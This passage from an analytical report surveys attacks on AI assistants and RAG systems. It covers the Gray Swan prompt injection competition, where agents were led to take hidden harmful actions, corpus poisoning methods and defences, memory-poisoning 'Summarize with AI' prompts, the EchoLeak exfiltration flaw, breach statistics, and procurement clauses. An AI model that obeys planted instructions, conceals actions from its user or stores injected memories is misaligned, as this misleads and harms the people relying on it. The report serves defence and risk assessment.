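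*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested this kind of concealment. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with government AI institutes and several AI developers, some of whose models were tested. Participants wrote text for one place in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to carry out a specified harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and participants had to write a fake marketing email that made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

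The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The success rate was 4.8% against agents that used tools such as email or shopping systems, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

These rates are much lower than those for false facts, but they include every participant's failed drafts, whereas the poisoning studies tested finished attacks. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Participants eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which few real attackers would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability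 within a single turn. The competition also placed the text directly in front of the agent, while in a RAG system the retriever would have to select it first.

Attackers do not need to practise on the system they intend to attack. The researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model. With only small changes, one template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

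Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added for the repeat test, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model that learns to ignore commands in documents doesn't thereby learn to detect false statements in them. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model to look for injected instructions. It cut the success rate of a simple prompt injection from 78% to 6%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded in more than 90% of cases. The detector caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. A company's prompt injection filter may therefore miss a document that states a false price.

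### Defences and what they assume

Some defences look for unusual passages. An early one measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. It failed against PoisonedRAG because GPT-4 had written the false statements, which read as smoothly as genuine ones. Rewording the user's question before the search also helped little. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%, because the reworded question still resembled the poisoned passages.

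Comparing the retrieved passages with one another works better when several are poisoned. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, a filter that looks for groups of suspiciously similar passages. When poisoned passages outnumbered genuine ones by four to one, it cut the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. It is also fast because it needs no extra calls to a language model. But a single poisoned passage has no near-copies for the filter to detect, and several genuine passages that quote the same contract may look more like a suspicious group.

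The system in *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) compares the retrieved passages using a second, independent model, removes any that open with a near-copy of the question, and can use a language model to check whether the rest contradict its existing knowledge. Against PoisonedRAG, with GPT-3.5-turbo answering, it cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. When the attacker reworded the question instead of copying it, the success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32%. Always running the language-model check lowered that to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer.

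That check depends on the model having already learned the answer, and so does AstuteRAG, which has the model reconcile the retrieved passages with what it learned in training. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, AstuteRAG reduced CorruptRAG's success on Natural Questions from 82% to 4% with GPT-5.2, but only from 83% to 66% with GPT-5-mini. This approach suits questions with answers in Wikipedia because large models have learned much of it, but no outside model has learned what a manufacturer pays for a part. Bin Munir and colleagues' check keeps a passage when the model is unsure, so it would probably let the false price through.

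Voting does not require the model to know the answer. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each and combines the answers, so a persuasive passage can influence only its own group's answer. Across six models, CorruptRAG and DenialRAG succeeded against it at most 20% of the time on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, where an answer may depend on facts from separate passages, the rate reached 42% with one model. RobustRAG also fails when the attacker controls a majority of the votes. In the test by Kim and colleagues, with four poisoned passages for every genuine one, 69% of attacks succeeded.

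If each of five retrieved passages had one vote and every genuine passage gave the true answer, an attacker would need to control three of them to win. An attacker often needs fewer, because many retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. In the purchasing example, only the contract's price clause and the earlier price list state the true price, so two poisoned passages would produce a tie and three would win. If only the contract gave the price, two would win.

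Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, offer a mathematical guarantee in place of a simple vote. Their method works as follows:

1. The system retrieves *k* passages and forms every possible subset of *n* passages.
2. It represents each subset as a point in space, so that subsets with similar content lie close together.
3. It finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these points, that contains more than half of them.
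4. It combines the passages in the subset at the centre and gives the result to the language model.

The method requires most subsets to contain no poisoned passage. If ε of the *k* passages are poisoned, C(*k* − ε, *n*) of the C(*k*, *n*) subsets of *n* passages are clean, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The method therefore requires C(*k* − ε, *n*) > ½ C(*k*, *n*). Eight passages form 56 subsets of three. One poisoned passage leaves 35 clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20.

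| Passages retrieved | Most poisoned passages an ideal one-passage, one-vote system can withstand | Most that meet the condition of Tan and colleagues, with subsets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | 7 | 3 |

When the condition holds, the proof sets a limit on how far poisoned passages can move the combined result, but it doesn't show that the final answer is correct. In experiments with eight retrieved passages and a poisoning rate of 20%, the method kept CorruptRAG's success rate between 0% and 6% across six models and three question sets. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46% to 1% and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 26% to 62%. It took about 6 seconds per answer, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

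Tan and colleagues' defence has the strongest results of these against a small number of poisoned passages, but it favours whatever most of the passages agree on. That is often the truth for a question about Wikipedia. But a contract amendment that changes a price may be the only document with the new figure, and a system that follows the majority could discard it along with the poisoned passages.

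### How realistic is the attacker's access?

None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could get a document into a corpus. The researchers put it there. The chance that a real attack produces a false answer is the product of three probabilities:

P(false answer) = P(passage enters the corpus) × P(retriever fetches it, once there) × P(model adopts it, once fetched)

Laboratory success rates include only the last two probabilities and assume the first is 1, meaning that every attempt gets past the company's controls. For Korn's ordinary false passage in simple RAG, the success rate is about 0.615 × 0.52, or 32%. If only one attempt in a hundred got past the controls, the overall chance would be about 0.3%.

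The first probability depends on where the documents come from. Zou and colleagues point to public sources such as Wikipedia, citing an estimate from research on training data that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of its documents. For a RAG system, an edit would also have to stay in place until the system next copied the page. Attackers can more easily publish their own pages, though a system that searches the whole web has many other pages to choose from. Zou and colleagues also mention insiders who add documents to a private corpus.

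The purchasing assistant has sources at both extremes:

| Source | Who can add a passage without breaking in | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | the company's legal department | an accomplice there, or a stolen account |
| Supplier uploads | every registered supplier | nothing beyond a normal upload |
| Web pages | anyone with a website | a page that the assistant's search finds |
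| The assistant's notes | the assistant itself | a document that gets it to save a false note |

The assumption of write access holds for supplier uploads because the company deliberately gave suppliers that access. A supplier also has something to gain from a false answer. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG require the attacker to know the true answer, and a supplier knows it for questions about its own prices. An outsider trying to change the answer about somebody else's contract would usually lack both the access and the knowledge.

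Most of the studies also assume that the attacker knows the exact question, but a few of its words can be enough to get a poisoned document retrieved. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 long scientific questions, a corpus of about 5,000 documents and five poisoned documents per question. When the attacker knew two randomly chosen words from the question, at least one poisoned document reached the top ten results for 39.5% of questions. With four words, this rose to 89.5%. The study measured only retrieval, so a model might still reject some of those documents. But a supplier can easily guess that a buyer's question about a price will include the supplier's name, the part number and the word "price".

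Researchers have done little work on keeping poisoned documents out of the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 studies by the stage at which each attack or defence acts. It found 42 attacks that poison the corpus before retrieval, but only four defences that act mainly at that stage, for example by tracking provenance. The other defences against poisoning act only after the document is in the corpus. In the purchasing example, the system may by then have lost the most useful evidence, which is that the €12.40 came from a contract both companies signed and the €14.20 from a file that one of them uploaded.

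## Have leaks or corrupted information done more harm so far?

Leaks have done far more documented harm than deliberate corruption of AI systems. Breach studies cover thousands of leaks and estimate what they cost, while most published reports of corrupted AI systems show only that someone attempted an attack or that one can work. But victims are much more likely to discover a leak than an answer planted by an attacker, so it is not clear from these records which has done more harm in total.

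### The case for worrying about leaks first

Leaks are frequent, well documented, costly and hard to undo. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. It draws on cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than a year earlier.

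IBM's figure comes from 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Customers' personal data was compromised in 52% of the breaches, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The organizations took an average of 183 days to discover the breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

A company cannot take back information once an outsider has copied it. It can replace a stolen password but not a customer's date of birth, and a rival that has seen its negotiated prices can keep using them. A false price list is easier to fix, provided somebody finds it. Once the company deletes the list, the AI system's next answer is correct, though the company may not recover what it has already overpaid.

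IBM's average is much higher than the cost of a typical incident. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed about 38,000 US cyber insurance claims with recorded losses, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Half of them cost more than $83,000, a tenth more than $920,000, and one in forty more than $5 million. A loss as large as IBM's average would rank near the top 2.5%. The datasets also differ in that Verizon's includes ransomware and fraud as well as leaks, and leaves out uninsured losses such as damage to reputation. But a few very large losses pull up any average, which is why Verizon reports medians.

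Both companies also found that data is exposed through shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. Nearly half of them involved lost or compromised data, and more than one in five organizations reported paying a regulatory fine. In Verizon's data from software that detects sensitive information leaving a company, shadow AI was the third most common risky action by well-meaning insiders, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Employees submitted source code to outside AI models more often than any other material. Samsung engineers also pasted source code into ChatGPT in 2023.

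These figures are weaker evidence of harm than the breach counts. An upload that breaks company policy gives data to an AI supplier, but the data may go no further. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, about $400,000 more than breaches in general, but shadow AI may not have caused the difference. Companies with poor control over their employees' AI tools may also have poor security in other ways.

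### Attacks on AI systems in IBM's study

IBM also asked about breaches of AI models and applications themselves. About 126 organizations in the study, or 21%, reported one, up from 13% a year earlier. The most common causes were ordinary weaknesses in the surrounding systems. Compromised plug-ins, applications or connections between programs accounted for 27% of cases, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%.

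In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the most expensive kind of incident was model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs confidential training data from a model's outputs. It cost $6.07 million on average. Prompt injection was second, at $5.89 million. Baker Donelson lists data poisoning among the other costly attacks but gives no figure.

Model inversion compromises confidentiality and data poisoning compromises integrity, but prompt injection can compromise either. Alston & Bird describe the prompt injections in IBM's study as attempts to manipulate AI applications "into disclosing data". If that description fits most of them, they were leaks that began with corrupted input. The average costs of these attacks are also too close together to rank from so few cases. The most common causes had about 34 cases each, so rarer kinds of attack probably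 had fewer.

IBM's researchers give a reason to expect attacks on a model's behaviour to be expensive. They write, in a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that such attacks "undermine how AI models reason and respond". A company then has to repair its systems and work out which of the model's answers it can still trust.

IBM selected organizations that had suffered a data breach, so its study is poorly suited to finding corruption that happens without a leak. A manufacturer that had lost no data would not have qualified, even if its purchasing assistant had quoted a false price for a year.

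### Corruption outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that companies are trying to corrupt AI assistants in everyday use. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor asks for a recommendation.

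Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries that included finance, health and legal services. One example involved a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were designed to put whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory. Website owners can get the buttons from free tools, whose promoters call the technique an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimization, is the practice of making pages rank higher in search results.

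All the prompts came from real businesses rather than criminals, and Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks such a button and later commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier, but it doesn't identify anyone who lost money. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for these links, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

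The public record of this case already contains an error. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents logged the case with an AI-written summary, and OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at "over 50". That seems to be the number of prompts, not the number of companies that wrote them. With so few documented cases, an error of that size could noticeably distort a count.

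An attacker can also reach an assistant through the web pages it searches, without getting anyone to click a button. Marketers use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for efforts to feature prominently in AI answers. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers found manipulated public web content can influence what AI systems answer. This supports the laboratory results on planted passages, but it doesn't show how often anyone uses the technique or what losses it has caused. The line between poisoning and ordinary marketing is also unclear. A company that publishes a flattering comparison of itself with its rivals is advertising, even if an assistant repeats the comparison as fact.

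If an agent has a memory, an attack can also do harm after a delay. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, describes a warning from the security company Forcepoint that attackers could plant false information in an agent's memory. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, told O'Flaherty that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, whereas a planted memory "may be recalled and acted on weeks later". In the purchasing assistant's memory, a false note that a supplier had passed its safety checks would remain even if somebody deleted the brochure that created it. Forcepoint's warning concerns a risk rather than a measured loss, but Microsoft's 50 prompts make the risk more credible because they show that businesses have already tried to plant such memories in other people's assistants.

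### A survey in which a quarter of firms reported poisoning

One survey suggests that corruption is already widespread. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 26% of about 3,000 security managers said their organizations had suffered a data poisoning attack. The article interprets this as training-data poisoning and says people had previously thought such attacks were more theoretical than widespread.

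It is doubtful that so many managers could have known. Many companies use models trained by others and cannot inspect the training data. A company that trains its own model would have to find the altered examples and then show that the changes were deliberate. Some can do this. For instance, a firm that trains a malware detector on outside files may notice attackers submitting misleading ones. Other respondents may have counted a blocked attempt, a badly labelled dataset or a false document in a RAG system's corpus.

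Let *p* be the share of organizations that somebody really poisoned, *d* the share of those that say so, and *f* the share of all other organizations that say so by mistake. The survey result is then

reported share = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The table shows two invented cases that both produce the survey's 26%.

| | Poisoning is common | Poisoning is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations really poisoned (*p*) | 50% | 1% |
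| Poisoned organizations that say so (*d*) | 50% | 50% |
| Other organizations that say so by mistake (*f*) | 2% | 25.8% |
| Reported share | 26% | 26% |

Other answers in the survey make a high error rate more plausible. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* reports that 29% of respondents said malware had affected their organizations, and 27% reported a cloud breach. It would be surprising if data poisoning, which requires access to a model's training data, were almost as common as malware. Even if the answers are accurate, leaks were more common than data poisoning. Customer data had been compromised at 34% of the organizations and employee data at 35%, and only 20% of respondents said they had lost no data in the past year.

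The research company Censuswide ran the survey for IO, also known as ISMS.online, which sells a platform for managing privacy and compliance. Alarming results help IO sell its platform, just as they help IBM, Microsoft and Verizon sell security services. It matters more that IBM and Verizon started from confirmed breaches, while IO relied on managers' beliefs about an event that is hard to confirm.

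IO's survey is better evidence of what managers think about. The four large surveys of AI risk discussed earlier did not offer deliberate corruption as an answer. IO's did, and a quarter of respondents chose it. In the same survey, 86% felt prepared to defend against data poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with a quarter having suffered it.

### Harm that nobody notices

Victims often learn of a leak from the person who caused it. In 41% of the ransomware incidents in IBM's study, according to Alston & Bird, attackers threatened to publish stolen data or otherwise damage the victim's reputation. Stolen data may also turn up for sale, and many laws then require the company to tell regulators and the people affected. A supplier who plants a false price, by contrast, has good reason to keep quiet, and anyone who notices the error will probably blame the model.

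Incident counts alone are not enough to determine whether planted answers are rare or are common but seldom noticed. Suppose that 1,000 leaks and 1,000 planted answers occur in a year, and that victims notice and report half of the leaks but only 1% of the planted answers. The records will contain 500 leaks and 10 planted answers. They would contain the same numbers if only 20 planted answers had occurred and victims had reported half of them.

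This uncertainty does not show that hidden corruption is common. Large losses tend to surface eventually, because budgets overrun and auditors compare invoices with contracts. Anyone who checked the signed contract would see that the company was paying €14.20 for a part priced at €12.40. Corruption that stays hidden is therefore more likely to cause many small losses than a few huge ones. Leaks also go unnoticed, and a company may never learn what happened to source code that an employee pasted into a chatbot.

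Verizon's definitions widen the gap further. It counts any event that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability as an incident, but calls it a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorized party. An attack that altered a company's records without copying them would therefore count among the more than 31,000 incidents, but not among the 22,000 breaches in the headline.

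### EchoLeak: a leak that began with corrupted input

Some cases fall into both categories. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and work files. An attacker needed only to send one specially written email, and the user did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's filter for injected prompts and got around its protection against malicious links.

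In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Like the supplier's brochure in the purchasing example, the email could make the assistant send out private data inside a web address. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, and Microsoft fixed it. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says attackers did not access sensitive user data, so the best-known attack of this kind has no known victims either.

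Software flaws receive an entry in a public catalogue, which GCVE (2025) reproduces. The entry for EchoLeak classifies it in several ways:

| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Title | information disclosure |
| Type of weakness | injection |
| Microsoft's severity score | 9.3 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality and low impact on integrity |
| US National Vulnerability Database's score | 7.5 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity |
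| Known exploitation, as of June 2025 | none |

The US database's rating of "none" for integrity is defensible, because these scores cover what an attacker could read, change or shut down, and EchoLeak let an attacker read data. But anyone who counts flaws by title or score will count EchoLeak as a leak. Only the listed weakness type shows that the attack worked because the assistant followed instructions in text from a stranger. IBM's figure for prompt injection may be ambiguous in the same way, since the study is about data breaches.

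The classification affects which defences a company considers. Willison attributes such attacks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. A company that sees only a leak will probably restrict the assistant's access to files or block outgoing links, and either could stop the theft. But the same email could instead have told the assistant to give the user a false answer. Blocking outgoing links would not prevent that, because no data needs to leave.

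### What the records can and cannot rank

Leaks have caused more documented harm than corrupted information, both in general and for AI. Breaches involving shadow AI have led to fines and measurable costs, whereas no comparable body of evidence estimates the losses from planted AI answers. That is a good reason for a company to start with leaks when it first budgets for security. But the records don't show which has done more harm in total, because nobody knows what share of planted answers goes undetected. They also don't show which will do more harm in the future, since agents that place orders can turn a false document directly into a loss.

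Outside AI, false information has done more harm to businesses than leaks, at least by the losses reported to the FBI. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a supplier and persuades a company to pay an invoice into the wrong bank account. The FBI lists $3 billion in losses from this crime in 2025, compared with $1.3 billion from breaches of personal data and $435 million from other data breaches. The comparison is rough because the figures cover only reported crimes, and companies may leave out the cost of investigating a breach or losing customers. The categories also overlap in practice, because the criminal often starts from a stolen email conversation, as Verizon notes.

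Corrupted software can be expensive as well. In Verizon's insurance data, software supply chain incidents made up only 2% of claims, but their median cost was about $253,000, three times the median for all claims. The costliest 2.5% exceeded $100 million. This category includes both attacks using malicious code and accidental outages caused by faulty updates.

Business email compromise deceives a person rather than an AI system, so it is not evidence of how much harm poisoned assistants have done. But it suggests why email fraud appears in the statistics and harm from poisoned assistants does not. When a company pays a criminal's account, the real supplier eventually asks for its money. If the purchasing assistant quotes €14.20 instead of €12.40, the company overpays the right supplier, which has no reason to complain.

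## What do procurement checklists ask AI suppliers?

Procurement checklists include questions for AI suppliers about wrong answers. Two short university forms have more questions about wrong answers than about leaks, but they treat wrong answers almost entirely as accidents rather than attacks. Longer security frameworks cover poisoning and prompt injection by name. The draft of a new US government contract clause mentioned neither, although several of its requirements would help against both. All of these questions and requirements are directed at the supplier, so they are of limited use when the poisoned documents belong to the buyer.

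### How a supplier questionnaire works

An organization that wants to buy software usually can't inspect how the supplier built it or runs it, so its security, privacy or purchasing staff send the supplier a list of questions before they sign a contract. The supplier's own employees answer the questions and attach evidence. The buyer's reviewers approve the purchase, reject it or set conditions, and may write the most important answers into the contract as promises.

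Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* is a typical short form, with 18 questions. The university's Data Ethics Committee uses it to review proposed uses of AI. Each question comes with a list of what to include and examples of a weak and a strong answer. For the question on protecting sensitive information, the weak example states that a trusted cloud platform encrypts the data. The strong one names the encryption standards, states that access is restricted to authorized staff and cites an auditor's report.

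The report in that example is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) requires every SOC 2 report to cover security but lets the company choose whether to include "processing integrity". A buyer who accepts the report as evidence needs to check whether it covers processing integrity.

The supplier answering the questions may also know little about the model, because many AI products are built on another company's. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the US government, writes that firms building on major developers' models cannot see the training data or internal workings. It adds that those developers don't issue compliance statements to individual customers, and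 it wants buyers to accept the developers' published certificates instead. The buyer would then be relying on a document that the supplier had not written and could not check.

### Two short forms, question by question

The University of Victoria's *Questions for PIAs involving AI* is even shorter, with three preliminary questions and seven about AI. Because the form is for privacy impact assessments (PIAs), it might be expected to lean towards confidentiality. It gives a reason for each AI question, which makes the questions easier to classify.

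The table sorts all 28 questions from the two universities' forms, using a classification original to this report. Each question counts once, under the property that its wording, examples or stated reason mainly concern. Integrity is used in its broad sense, which includes accidental errors. Questions about fairness, law, human oversight, accountability and general support count as "other".

| Main concern | Purdue | Victoria | Example |
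|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 2 | 2 | whether the buyer's data will train the model (Victoria) |
| Integrity | 5 | 3 | how the supplier evaluates performance (Purdue) |
| Availability | 0 | 0 | – |
| Other | 11 | 5 | who is responsible if the AI makes a mistake (Purdue) |
| Total | 18 | 10 | |

Integrity questions outnumber confidentiality questions by eight to four, so these forms don't focus mainly on data leakage. Some of the classifications are debatable. Purdue also asks how people review the system's output and how they can override it, and counting those two as integrity questions would raise its integrity total from five to seven.

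Only two of the eight integrity questions concern deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. Victoria asks whether the algorithm undergoes adversarial testing, which checks whether someone can force it to behave in an unintended way. Purdue's safety question suggests red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. The other six concern accuracy, performance in new settings, reproducible results, updates, correction and the origin of training data. Neither form mentions poisoning, prompt injection, or who can add or change the documents a system retrieves.

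Purdue's example of red-teaming is also about a leak. In its strong answer, staff tried to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salary data, succeeded in two of ten attempts, and adjusted the chatbot's standing instructions before release. A supplier that followed this example would test for leaks but not for whether strangers can feed the chatbot false information. Ten attempts are also too few. An assistant that failed on 3% of attempts, roughly the overall rate in Gray Swan AI's prompt injection competition, would pass a ten-attempt test about 74% of the time.

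Both forms ask where the training data came from, which could help a reviewer judge the risk that it was poisoned. Victoria says it asks because badly licensed data could expose the university to legal liability or force it to stop using the model. Purdue asks about the data's provenance, quality and licences, and its example of a strong answer ends with an assurance that no student data is used for training. A reviewer checking the answer for licences and student records may have no reason to consider tampering.

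That answer also describes a RAG system with access to about 500 of a department's own policy documents. Purdue presents this description as specific enough to evaluate. It includes the number of documents and their general subject, but not who can edit them or whether anyone would notice a change. A single altered document could make the system misinform students about a deadline.

Two university forms can't show what companies ask, and both universities may run separate security reviews that cover attacks. But the forms fit the pattern in the management surveys and university guidelines, which list wrong answers as a common concern but hardly mention that someone might cause them on purpose.

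### What the longer frameworks add

Security specialists have written much longer lists that also cover deliberate corruption. The largest is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives, which state what an organization should achieve, and a companion questionnaire with 320 questions. Only 13 of the objectives, about 5%, are in the model security section, but objectives in other sections, such as the one on data, also protect against tampering. The matrix links its controls to types of threat, including data poisoning and model manipulation as well as the disclosure of sensitive data.

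Universities have their own long questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). Version 4 added questions about AI, including whether the supplier vets and validates training data before use and whether it limits what a language model is allowed to do. The second question matters for prompt injection because a hidden instruction can do less damage through an assistant with few permissions.

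HITRUST, which certifies companies' security and began in health care, offers a certification for AI systems. The certification's list of threats includes poisoning and prompt injection. An outside assessor must check the supplier's controls, whereas a questionnaire alone records only what the supplier claims.

Some procurement tools therefore do cover integrity attacks, and whether a buyer asks about them depends on which tool it picks. A small purchasing team may prefer ten questions to 320, but the two short forms leave out most of what the specialists added. No count of how many buyers use each kind is available, so the frameworks show what buyers could ask but not what they usually ask.

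### The US government's first draft

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts used across the US government, went further than asking questions and wrote a standard clause that sets out what sellers of AI must do. It drafted the clause in March, revised it in June and issued the final version in the autumn.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave confidentiality far more space than integrity. One paragraph listed six requirements for handling government data. Four restricted who could see the data, where it could be kept, how it was separated from other customers' data and how long the contractor could hold it. A fifth required tools for recording how the data was processed. The sixth covered both confidentiality and integrity, requiring reasonable safeguards against unauthorized access and disclosure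 and against "loss, damage, destruction, unauthorized alteration, or corruption".

This last requirement would have made contractors protect an agency's RAG corpus from tampering, because GSA's definition of government data included "knowledge bases" and documents submitted to the system. If the manufacturer in the purchasing example had bought its assistant on the same terms, the seller would have had to stop an intruder from changing €12.40 to €14.20 in a stored contract. But the requirement applied only to "unauthorized" changes, so it would not have covered a false price list from a parts supplier, which has permission to upload.

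Another provision would have helped with the false price list. For systems that use retrieval, the draft required "complete source attribution including direct links and relevant excerpts" from the material behind an answer. A buyer who followed the links could have seen that €14.20 came from an uploaded file, not the signed contract.

The draft contained other protections against wrong answers:

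- The contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system was truthful and acknowledged uncertainty.
- The contractor had seven days to report any change that materially reduced the truthfulness of outputs.
- The government could run its own automated tests on the system as set up for its users, and suspend the system if it performed badly.
- The contractor had to report security incidents within 72 hours, using the definition in federal law, which covers threats to integrity as well as confidentiality.

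GSA did not mention poisoning or prompt injection in the draft. It also wrote the truthfulness rules with political bias in mind, placing them under the heading "Unbiased AI Principles", beside a ban on favouring "ideological dogmas".

### From "systems" to "data within" systems

In June, GSA renamed the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, an analysis by the law firm Venable, says the new title suggests a shift from protecting the system to protecting the data inside it. It adds that the change may be mere rebranding, because many provisions still controlled the system itself.

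The June text supports Venable's doubt. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, the draft defined a language model system as the whole environment in which a model operates, including system prompts, knowledge bases and retrieval mechanisms. An attacker could use any of these to change the model's answers. The Alliance asked GSA to delete this wording, arguing that it could bring ordinary search software under the clause merely because a language model used the results.

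The June draft also barred contractors from introducing "partisan or ideological judgments" through the selection of training data, fine-tuning, RAG references or system prompts. An outside attacker could corrupt an AI system through some of the same routes. But the ban would not apply to a poisoned document that gives a false price, because the document contains no ideology and the contractor didn't put it there.

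GSA did consider one outside attacker, a foreign owner or controller of a model. It asked the public whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign ownership or control, where changes to a model could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". This is an integrity concern, and it nearly describes a backdoor. GSA responded by restricting who could own, control or operate a model, but such restrictions don't protect against a document planted by someone unconnected to the model's developer.

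Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the two drafts provision by provision in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. They found that only the truthfulness and neutrality rules became stricter, because contractors now had to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts. The revised draft kept the requirement for an auditable record of how a system reached its answer, including what it retrieved.

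### When secrecy makes errors harder to find

Some of the confidentiality rules could have made corrupted answers harder to detect. The June draft required controls that kept the contractor's staff from viewing government data, which included the system's answers, during normal operations. The Coalition complained that the draft did not make clear whether people could still review answers for accuracy, even at the government's request.

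The rule on testing for errors had the same problem. Both drafts required contractors to evaluate outputs regularly against "verified factual sources", but excluded "Data Outputs", the term for content the system generated under the contract. The exclusion was presumably meant to keep contractors from reading the answers the system gave the government. But it also meant that even thorough testing on public facts could miss a false answer that arose only from an agency's own documents.

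Logging raised a similar difficulty. The June text, as quoted by the Coalition, called for contractors' audit logs to track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Such a log might show that the system retrieved five passages at 10:14, but not that one of them contained a false price. The agency could still have investigated using the separate record of sources and retrieval, but the Business Software Alliance warned that these more detailed records could expose sensitive information. The concerns about tracing and confidentiality are both reasonable, because the evidence needed to trace a planted answer is often the information that a confidentiality rule is meant to protect.

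### What companies objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several changes but wanted narrower rules on who owned data, a phased timetable and relief from requirements that developers of open-weight models could not meet.

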